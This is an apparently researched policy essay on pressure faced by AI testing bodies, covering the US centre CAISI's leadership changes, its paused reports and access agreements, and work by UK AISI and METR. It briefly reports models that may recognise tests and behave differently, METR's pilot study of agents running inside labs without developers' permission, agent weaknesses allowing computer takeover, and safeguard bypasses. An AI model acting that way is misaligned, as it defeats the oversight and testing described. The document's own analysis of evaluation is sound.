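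Public Citizen's *Delay and Secrecy* (2019) says that the commission needs the company's agreement to release information, while the Mintz document replies that the company has no veto because the commission makes every decision. The statute supports Mintz, but in practice a company can often get a warning reworded or postponed because it can add months of work and the risk of a lawsuit. An agency with limited staff may choose to issue a vague statement now rather than wait until next year to issue a precise one.

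The commission can avoid the procedure by leaving out anything that identifies a manufacturer. That encourages it to issue general advice like the Bureau's on battery additives, and a parent who reads that some sleepers are dangerous may not learn whether their own is one of them. The NTSB's 1975 law was narrower. It gave companies a right to comment only before the board released their trade secrets to the public, not before it released any unfavourable fact about them, and the board could skip the comment period if the delay would endanger health or safety.

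### What the surviving records leave out

These four bodies differ from the Bureau in more than one way. BRE worked in another country, the NTSB investigates disasters that are already in the news, and NIST had dozens of companies to criticise in its face recognition study instead of one. We therefore can't attribute what happened to BRE entirely to its fees, or the calm reception of NIST's study entirely to voluntary entry. The cases are better evidence that a particular kind of pressure can work than of how often it works.

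These cases also left unusually good records. The public has a detailed account of the 2001 cladding tests because 72 people died and a public inquiry could demand the documents. The FAA's attempt to rewrite the collision report appears in a Senate document because senators investigated the board's political appointments three years later. When they asked Reed about the threat to discipline members, he replied that he had no minutes, notes or memoranda because the conversations had been informal, so without those hearings there might be no account of the threat.

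Secrecy can hide industry pressure for years. The Commerce Department's Aeronautics Branch began investigating air crashes in 1926 and soon decided to keep its findings secret. *The "Rock"* (Johnson, 2000) describes how newspapers and politicians began to press for disclosure in late 1928. The branch changed its policy only after a 1931 crash killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach. If an airline or manufacturer had persuaded the branch to soften a finding before then, outsiders would have had no published report to compare with the evidence.

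The missing cases could make testing laboratories look either more or less independent. Some laboratories must have refused improper requests without telling anyone, as the NTSB did in 1970, and those refusals are as hard to find as the cases where laboratories gave in. But a refusal at least gives the official who made the request a reason to complain or retaliate, which may leave a record. If the NTSB had agreed to tone down a few sentences about the FAA, the published report would have looked like any other, and the only people who knew would have had good reason to keep quiet.

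## What has happened to the US government's AI testing centre?

Historians have had seventy years to study the papers on AD-X2, but the troubles of the US government's AI testing centre began only in 2025. Much of what the public knows about them comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. An executive order, several letters from members of Congress and NIST's website provide firmer evidence, but they leave gaps on some of the most important points.

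### Staff cuts and a new name

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the centre was just over a year old and was still called the AI Safety Institute. He rescinded President Biden's order on AI safety but left the institute in place. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in early February that she was leaving. The director of NIST, the institute's parent agency, had stepped down at the start of the year, so neither body had a permanent head.

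On 20 February, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) described press reports that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The plan targeted people still on probation, which usually lasts a year in a federal job. That included most of the AI Safety Institute's staff, because the institute was so new. The figure of 500 was only a plan, and it is unclear how many of the institute's staff lost their jobs. The government was making similar cuts at other agencies, so there is no reason to think that a test result provoked this one.

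Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing. When he renamed the institute CAISI that June, he complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security. Mitchell quotes him as promising that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The institute's guidelines were voluntary, however, so they had not legally limited anyone.

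### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the centre. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. Accounts differ on whether he had started the job. According to Mitchell's unnamed sources, the department picked his replacement, Chris Fall, while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. The department thanked Burns and said only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

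Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, which had effectively blacklisted the company in February for refusing to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. That makes the reported reason plausible, though the department did not confirm it. Burns would also have had a conflict of interest as head of testing, which was a reasonable argument against him. He had recently worked for two of the tested companies, and their competitors could have objected. But the department presumably knew this when it chose him, and it could have kept him out of tests of his former employers' models.

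Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned as head of the centre after about three months. His resignation became public on 20 July, and Stanciuc (2026) reported it the next day in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. SAN's account gives no reason for the resignation. The Commerce Department said a permanent director could follow within weeks.

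More than three months later, the centre still had no permanent director. On 8 November ABC News carried an Associated Press (AP) article reporting that the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director. Arvind Raman, formerly dean of engineering at Purdue University, had become NIST's director that summer; NIST (2026) announced his confirmation by the Senate on 6 July. An acting head who also runs the rest of NIST has many other programmes to protect, and so has more to lose from a quarrel over one AI report than a director with no other duties.

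### Executive Order 14409, step by step

On 2 June 2026, while Fall was still director, Trump signed an order that gave other agencies the lead in testing AI models for one kind of danger. The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is largely about defending government computer networks. Section 3 concerns frontier models and their cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. It works like this:

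1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, develop classified tests of what models can do. They must consult several other officials, including the secretary of commerce, who acts through NIST's director.
2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and officials of the Department of War. NIST is not on this shorter list.
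3. A company developing a model can ask the government whether the model meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The company and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can use the model early to strengthen their defences.

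Suppose a company plans to give a new model to selected banks on 31 March. Under the order, it could let the government start testing on 1 March. The 30 days end when the banks receive the model, and the general public might get it later. The company can also skip the procedure, because the order rules out any compulsory licence or clearance.

The order is less clear about who applies the threshold to a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as having the NSA's director both set the standard and judge models against it. The federation, which protested against Astin's dismissal in 1953, objects that nobody outside could then catch a mistake. Its reading is reasonable, because the order gives "such a determination" to the director just after mentioning both the threshold and the designation of models. The arrangement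 resembles NIST's deference to the NSA over Dual_EC_DRBG, except that this time NIST has no assured part in the decision.

The order does not mention the centre, even though it had been testing frontier models for cyber capabilities. NIST's parent, the Commerce Department, almost had no role either. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft left the secretary of commerce off the list of officials to consult, and that the signed version added the secretary. The draft also allowed up to 90 days of early access, while some industry officials had pushed for 14.

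The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes that the order did not define a covered frontier model, provide new money, or specify what resources the testing would need. It adds that dangerous models could escape testing if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that CISA, which was supposed to help design the tests, had lost a third of its staff.

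### The reported order to stop publishing

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The centre would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the *Journal* that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

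The instruction is not public. Members of Congress later wrote letters about it, but the letters cite press reports and so do not independently confirm it. The AP article in November also reported that the centre had stopped publishing. That is better evidence, since outsiders could by then see that it had stopped, but it does not establish who gave the instruction or how it was worded.

The administration's reasons are easier to find for the executive order than for the pause. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI. The order refers to "new national security considerations" that come with more capable models. According to the *Journal*, the pause came as officials grew more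 worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

The argument for keeping some results secret is serious. A report that ranks models by how well they break into networks could help criminals and foreign spies choose which one to steal or misuse. Publishing the test questions would also let developers train their models on the answers, which would make later scores meaningless. The argument is strongest for models the public cannot yet use and much weaker for those already on sale, which anyone can try. It also does not explain why the centre could not publish a short summary. CAISI had kept the questions in several of its own tests private while publishing the scores. According to NIST's web page on the centre, its job includes leading "unclassified evaluations", so most of its results should not be official secrets,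 though they may contain companies' secrets.

Rivalry within the administration may also have mattered. Some officials told the *Journal* that the executive order had assigned a new group work CAISI was already doing. The newspaper called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Nine days later, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described the same two men as clashing over AI policy while Fall, at the centre, held technical meetings. These accounts are also anonymous, and officials who lose an internal argument have reasons to tell journalists it was about power. But rivalry and security are compatible explanations, since an official who believes test results are dangerous will usually also want his own office to control them.

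### What the centre published, before and after

The pause deprived outsiders of only a small supply of reports, because the centre had not been publishing many. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) claims that the centre had "already published more than 40 model evaluations", which is very unlikely. NIST's website shows only a handful of public reports on particular models, so the figure probably counts evaluations that the centre had completed, most of which stayed private.

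The best-known reports were about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. CAISI published the first on 30 September 2025, under a headline about the "shortcomings and risks" it had found, and one on DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. The Bureau would have avoided such a headline about a named product. But DeepSeek could not ask a governor or senator to complain on its behalf, as the sellers of Aquella and AD-X2 had done.

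Two more reports, both on Chinese models, came out after the pause supposedly began. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 17 July, nine days after the centre finished the work and a month after the model's release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with the British institute, followed on 23 July, before the developer, Moonshot AI, had released the model's weights. The AP's statement that the centre had stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad for the summer. The instruction may have covered only American models, or officials may have allowed exceptions for foreign ones.

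Since then the centre seems to have published guidance but no new model evaluations. In November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra help a model gives a person attempting a task. The centre, now named CAISSI, also issued advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. NIST lists both among its AI news, along with the Kimi K3 report, but no later model evaluation. The list omits GLM-5.2, though, so it may be missing others. When the Bureau turned from testing radio sets to writing test methods in the 1920s, retailers could at least get results from a private laboratory.

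#### Did it ever criticise an American model?

The centre published at least one finding that an American company might have disliked, while it still had its original name, the AI Safety Institute. In November 2024, it and its British counterpart reported that publicly known methods of getting round the built-in safeguards of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked in most cases. The two institutes added that other companies' models had similar weaknesses, which softened the criticism.

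Reports since the renaming have used American models mainly as a standard that Chinese models fail to reach. CAISI's full assessment of GLM-5.2 compared the Chinese model with three named American ones. On a test of exploiting flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, compared with 38 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 41 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive questions about biology far more often than the American models did. It beat some of them on a few mathematics tests, but by margins too small to embarrass their developers.

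Mythos Preview's 57 percent on the browser test is a win for an American company in a contest between countries, but to someone worried about cyberattacks, it means that the model is the most dangerous of the four if its safeguards fail. This is because CAISI ran the test with some of the American models' safeguards switched off. The Kimi K3 report can also be read both ways. In a simulated attack on a company's network, the Chinese model completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The two institutes presented this as a Chinese shortfall. They wrote far less about what the American figure implied, and mostly did not name the American models in the text.

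The centre's staff found serious faults in American products, but in one case the public heard about them from the company that made the product. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI disclosed that its work with NIST had uncovered two previously unknown weaknesses in its AI agent. An attacker could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was operating and impersonate its user on other websites. OpenAI's engineers thought the weaknesses were useless to an attacker until researchers combined them with a known way of hijacking AI agents. Telling the company privately was probably the right way to get the faults fixed, but it also let OpenAI choose when to reveal them and how to describe them.

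### Letters from Congress

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June 2026. He supported the administration's work on cybersecurity and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked that the centre be able to continue its work and, "to the extent possible", publish its research (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

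Budd's reasons were mainly commercial and strategic. He argued that published tests helped American researchers and companies, and that the reports on DeepSeek had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He did not suggest that the public needed to know about dangers in American models. An administration could have done most of what Budd asked for in his letter by allowing only reports on Chinese models. The two July reports were both about Chinese models, although there is no evidence that his letter prompted them.

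MeriTalk reports that five Democratic senators wrote on 3 August to ask for an unclassified explanation of how the government decided to restrict access to advanced models. Commerce had ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreign users of its two most advanced models. The senators wrote that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models could push customers towards Chinese ones (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). Their complaint was about the government's use of its power and did not concern the centre's reports.

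In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, objected that the centre was no longer publishing results on how Chinese models manipulate their answers (Khanna, 2026). The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) identifies the missing subjects as propaganda and censorship, and links the change to the lack of a permanent director. The GLM-5.2 assessment supports his claim, since it covers the model's abilities, security and safeguards but has no section on propaganda or censorship. It does not explain the omission, and the reason may just be that a short-staffed centre ran fewer tests.

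AP reports that Congress asked about the halt in August, but Budd had already asked in June. His letter also shows that support for publication was not purely partisan.

### The missing framework and the move towards the White House

The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework under which companies would submit their models. The White House finalised it in August, but CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished. On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists was still objecting that the government had no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, which suggests that little had changed. Secrecy is harder to justify for the procedure than for the test questions, where it protects the tests. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what companies have agreed to, whether the government may publish anything or what happens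 when the two sides disagree.

By then the White House was building another structure. In September Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Soon after meeting their leaders, he announced a new task force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). He named four officials to run it, but it had no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). One of the four, the director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, might let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026). This could give the tested companies more say over the standards than they have at NIST.

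On 12 October Reuters reported that officials from the testing centre would move to the White House. The AP article of 8 November described a looser arrangement, in which a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. AP's sources were two former government officials who asked for anonymity to protect the current staff. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. AP also called the centre "an independent division of the Commerce Department", which overstates its position, since no statute had made it independent of the secretary or the president.

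An informal reporting line can influence a report even if nobody issues an order. Staff who know that a White House office will see a draft may leave out a finding they expect it to dislike. They may also show the office a draft before their formal superiors have approved it, and there may be no record of the office's comments. Critics told AP that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, but AP gave no example of a finding that the White House had changed.

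Other people told AP that closeness to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026), Kratsios himself had agreed that it needed more money, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a supporter in Congress, put the right figure near $100 million.

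White House support might help with the president's budget request, but Congress has to provide the money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how lawmakers tried to write a larger sum into a House bill in June but gave up because a rule barred them from exceeding the House Appropriations Committee's ceiling, then $20 million. A friendlier White House would not automatically remove that obstacle. A powerful sponsor may also expect to set the priorities, as Los Alamos did when it took over the Bureau's SEAC computer.

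### How close is this to 1953?

In 1953 Jess Ritchie's complaint about a measurement led to Astin's dismissal. No company is known to have made a similar complaint about the centre in 2026, and the centre had published little that could hurt an American developer. The officials who reportedly stopped its reports were responsible for national security. As far as outsiders can tell, they thought the results were too sensitive to publish rather than wrong.

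The only visible disagreement over a measurement involved a Chinese company. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI tested the model on programming problems that CAISI had written and kept private, so the model could not have learned the answers beforehand. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which is older than both of the models Z.ai had compared it to. Ritchie would have complained to his senator about such a result, but American politicians had no reason to defend Z.ai.

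American AI companies did not all want less testing, either. In the week before the reported halt, OpenAI called for a stronger centre, and by August it had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also signed agreements that let the centre test their models, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The companies had good commercial reasons to want a competent tester. In June the Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's models before the new classified tests could have started, apparently after a warning from another company. A developer might well prefer testing by a laboratory it knows to a sudden order based on a rival's complaint.

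But a company can support a well-funded testing centre and still want short tests and private reports. Some industry officials wanted to cut the 90-day access period to 14 days. The Brennan Center adds that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, dropped his opposition to the order after the period was cut to 30 days. The evidence therefore rules out the simple explanation that industry had the centre silenced, but a centre that said little publicly may still have suited industry well.

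Burns and Astin both lost the top job because of a decision made above them, but Astin had defended a particular finding, and Burns had hardly had time to produce one. If the reports about Anthropic are right, Burns's case is closer to that of Condon, whose opponents attacked him for the people he knew. However, the secretary of commerce defended Condon in 1948, whereas the Commerce Department itself decided to remove Burns.

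The centre's silence on its test results is the closest match to the events of 1953, when the Commerce Department banned the Bureau's battery reports. That ban apparently never ended. The pause of June 2026 was supposed to last only while agencies carried out the executive order. The framework was due by 1 August and the White House finished it that month, but AP found in November that the centre was still silent about the safety of the models it tested.

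The centre's staff also have much less power to resist than the Bureau's did. Threats to resign mattered in 1953 because the military needed the Bureau. In 2026 the centre was tiny and had already lost people, and the executive order had given the most sensitive cyber tests to other agencies. If its remaining scientists threatened to resign, the White House could let them leave and still have the NSA's tests.

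## How does voluntary access affect what an AI testing body can find and publish?

The American developers that asked for a stronger testing centre in 2026 still controlled what it could test. A company that disliked the terms of NIST's face recognition tests stayed out, and everyone could see that it was missing. A company with a frontier model can take part and still limit what the tester learns by sending a late version of the model, allowing only a few days with it or keeping its training records private.

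### What a tester needs from the company

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Until recently, outside testers often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this can be too late, because a developer's own staff may use a model long before the public does. A model that works against its developer could therefore do damage before any outsider has examined it. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo tests models for a living and wants deeper access for itself, but its point about timing is hard to dispute. A company can limit outside testing by supplying only one checkpoint, or by continuing to train the model after the test.

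Testers also need a version of the model without safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters. If the public version refuses a tester's request to break into a network, the tester still doesn't know whether the model is able to do it, and someone who steals the model or keeps trying might get past the refusal. Testers need the version with safeguards too, to find out how well the safeguards work. A company that supplies only that version makes the model look less capable than it is. So does a company that removes only some of the safeguards, because the model may then fail a task by refusing part of it.

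UK AISI had four days, from 10 to 13 November 2026, to test a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The institute made 12 attempts to break into a simulated company network with the model, and the median attempt took 15.4 hours. They would not have fit into four days one after another, so the institute must have run several at once. A company can therefore restrict a test by capping how heavily the tester may use the model, even if it allows plenty of days. The simulated network had taken five months to build, so if the staff thought of a new test during those four days, they would probably have had to save it for the next model.

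Some dangers do not show up in a model's answers. To judge whether a company would notice its own AI agents misbehaving, a tester needs to see the company's monitoring records, its training data and the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Talking to staff helps the tester interpret this material. When access is voluntary, the company can choose which records to show, or let the tester read everything but quote almost nothing.

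Each of these limits can have an innocent explanation. Launch dates move, engineers are busy, training records contain trade secrets, and a powerful model without safeguards is risky to share. A tester who suspects obstruction will therefore usually struggle to prove it, and will also need the same company's cooperation to test its next model.

### What the American agreements disclose

The US centre's first access agreements date from August 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum under which the institute would receive major new models before and after public release. The institute would also work with each company on research into measuring and reducing risks, and it planned to join its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements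 to both companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

On 5 May 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, it had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and a spokesperson confirmed that they were continuing under updated memoranda. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives more detail than the 2024 announcement. Developers "frequently" supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards, staff from other agencies could take part in the tests, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

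NIST said the 2026 agreements were meant to share information, encourage voluntary product improvements and help the government understand AI capabilities and international competition. It did not list informing the public as a purpose, and neither announcement mentions publishing results.

NIST also left out most of the terms that would show what the centre can require of companies. Its announcements give no minimum number of days before release and no definition of a "major" new model. NIST did not say whether a company can decline a particular test, see a draft report or remove passages from it. The word "frequently" suggests that developers sometimes kept the safeguards on, but NIST did not explain who decides. When officials reportedly halted the centre's public reports in June, outsiders could not tell whether the companies had ever agreed to publication.

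Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three new agreements without giving a reason, according to Transformer. Transformer's sources said the centre was still testing frontier models, so the removal does not mean the agreements had ended, but it left the public with even less information. The Bureau's 1937 rules for referee tests were far more open, since anyone could read what the parties had to sign before the work began.

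### UK AISI has more money but no power to compel

UK AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no direct regulatory powers. In mid-2026 Transformer put UK AISI's funding at almost six times that of the American centre, which then had about $15 million for the year, including part of a loan. That estimate and the Associated Press's later comparison imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. UK AISI also had more than three times as many staff as the American centre.

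The institute's leaders are close to the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. These connections help worrying results reach someone who can act on them. They also leave the institute exposed to political pressure, because a minister who disliked a report would have authority over it, as Weeks had over Astin.

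The British institute's early experience shows that developers can promise access without promptly providing it. At a summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet given the institute pre-release access to their newest models, and that only Google DeepMind had come close to doing so. None of the companies had broken a law, and Anthropic said it was working with the institute on how such tests might operate. The institute has since had early access to models from several developers.

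UK AISI publishes more than the American centre does. It says it had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years by the time of its trends report, an overview of AI progress. It also publishes reports on individual, named models. Other findings reach the public through the developers, who choose the wording and the date, as OpenAI did with the agent weaknesses that NIST helped to find. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the American centre found.

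Less is public about the terms of UK AISI's access than about its results. The summary page of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the institute ran the tests with cyber safeguards disabled. It does not explain who set the dates, whether OpenAI saw the report before publication or what OpenAI could have asked the institute to remove.

### A simple model of the decision to publish

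Suppose a testing body has found something that a company would rather keep private. Publishing the finding is worth B to the testing body, and future access to the company's models is worth V. Publishing raises the chance of losing that access by q.

If the testing body stays silent, it keeps V. If it publishes, it gains B but keeps V only with probability 1 − q, so it can expect B + (1 − q)V. It therefore gains by publishing only if

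B > qV.

Suppose a testing body values publishing a finding at 2 and continued access at 20, and publishing carries a 15% chance of losing that access. Publishing is then worth 2 + 0.85 × 20, or 19, while silence is worth 20, so the testing body stays silent. If the law guarantees access, as the European Union's rules partly do, the chance of losing it falls to zero. Publishing is then worth 22, and the testing body publishes.

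A testing body may decide not to publish even if no company threatens it. With these numbers, a 10 percent risk of losing access is enough to remove the reason to publish, and a cautious official might imagine a risk that large without any evidence. Better access can make the problem worse because it raises V, the value of future access. If V were only 10, the same testing body would publish, because the expected loss, qV, would be 1.5.

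In this model, minor criticisms are more likely to go unpublished than serious ones. If the finding were serious enough for B to be 5, publishing would be worth 22 and the testing body would go ahead. Plain language is also at risk. Suppose the testing body can soften its report so that B falls from 2 to 1.5 but q falls from 0.15 to 0.05. The softened report is worth 20.5, more than either silence or the blunt version, and readers could not tell that it had been softened.

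But the model leaves out what a company would lose by ending access. A developer that cut off a government tester after a bad report might look to customers and legislators as if it had something to hide. The government could also retaliate, a risk Anthropic had reason to consider after the Commerce Department restricted two of its models in June 2026. The developer would also lose expert help in finding faults. All of this lowers q, perhaps to nearly zero for a large and well-known company.

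If a testing body never publishes unwelcome findings, people stop trusting its favourable ones, and developers then gain less by submitting to its tests. Even guaranteed access would not ensure publication, because a minister or a White House official can stop a report regardless of what the company wants.

### Findings that testers published, and some they left out

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has openly described making this kind of trade-off. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developer's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have done this on a small scale, but could not have made the operation very hard to shut down.

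The companies had no right to approve that report, an improvement on earlier arrangements in which METR had to submit some reports for approval. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with the companies and that this had affected its judgment. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor very relevant to the main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These are the low-value criticisms that the model predicts a tester will give up first.

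A more serious weakness was that any company could leave the pilot silently before approving the use of its private information, which could have kept its worst results out of the report. Four companies appear in the report, and outsiders cannot tell whether any others took part and dropped out.

The record of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is more encouraging. In April 2026 it tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

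The institute then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike its earlier networks, this one had no planted weakness, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 of its completed attempts, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin gives the median cost of a successful attack as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

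The institute's staff also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done on its networks before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he had expected the network to "hold for a lot longer".

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains the limits of the results. The safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. An ordinary customer could not expect to break into a real company's network with the public version. But the safeguards had to be off because the institute was measuring the model's ability.

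This is good evidence that UK AISI will publish an alarming result and name the product. OpenAI gave the institute its newest models after the report on GPT-5.5, and Anthropic gave it Mythos Preview after the 2024 report on bypassing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards. q seems low for findings of this kind.

Still, the December report was fairly easy for OpenAI to accept. OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical", at launch, and the institute's results supported that rating. A high hacking score also helps OpenAI advertise the model as capable. The report came out about two weeks after the launch, so it could not have influenced anyone deciding whether to use the model on its first day. Publishing a report before a launch would be a harder test of the institute's independence if the findings contradicted the developer's claim that its model was safe.

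### METR's redacted report on Anthropic

Private evaluators face much the same problem as the government bodies, and several have published their terms in more detail. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by the developers or by assessors they have chosen. That overlooks the British and American government testers, but private evaluators do work only where a developer invites them.

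In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that METR's staff had started to receive it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six of them were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic could require them to redact certain sensitive findings but could not veto their publications. Anthropic gave its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

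METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic under these terms from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

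In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. It also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but called that judgment substantially uncertain.

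Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, telling METR that this was to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose the redactions and say whether a finding depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic has a serious reason for withholding evidence. If its internal methods have doubled its rate of progress, publishing them could help rivals do the same, which would be bad for safety as well as for Anthropic's business. But readers cannot check METR's estimate against evidence that Anthropic has removed. METR added that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it, so other experts might have read it differently. When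 Astin's critics attacked the Bureau's battery tests, a committee of outside scientists supported the Bureau, and its support carried weight because it could examine the work. Here the public has to rely on METR's judgment and its honesty about what is missing.

The redactions did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR published this unwelcome conclusion while its staff still depended on Anthropic's goodwill.

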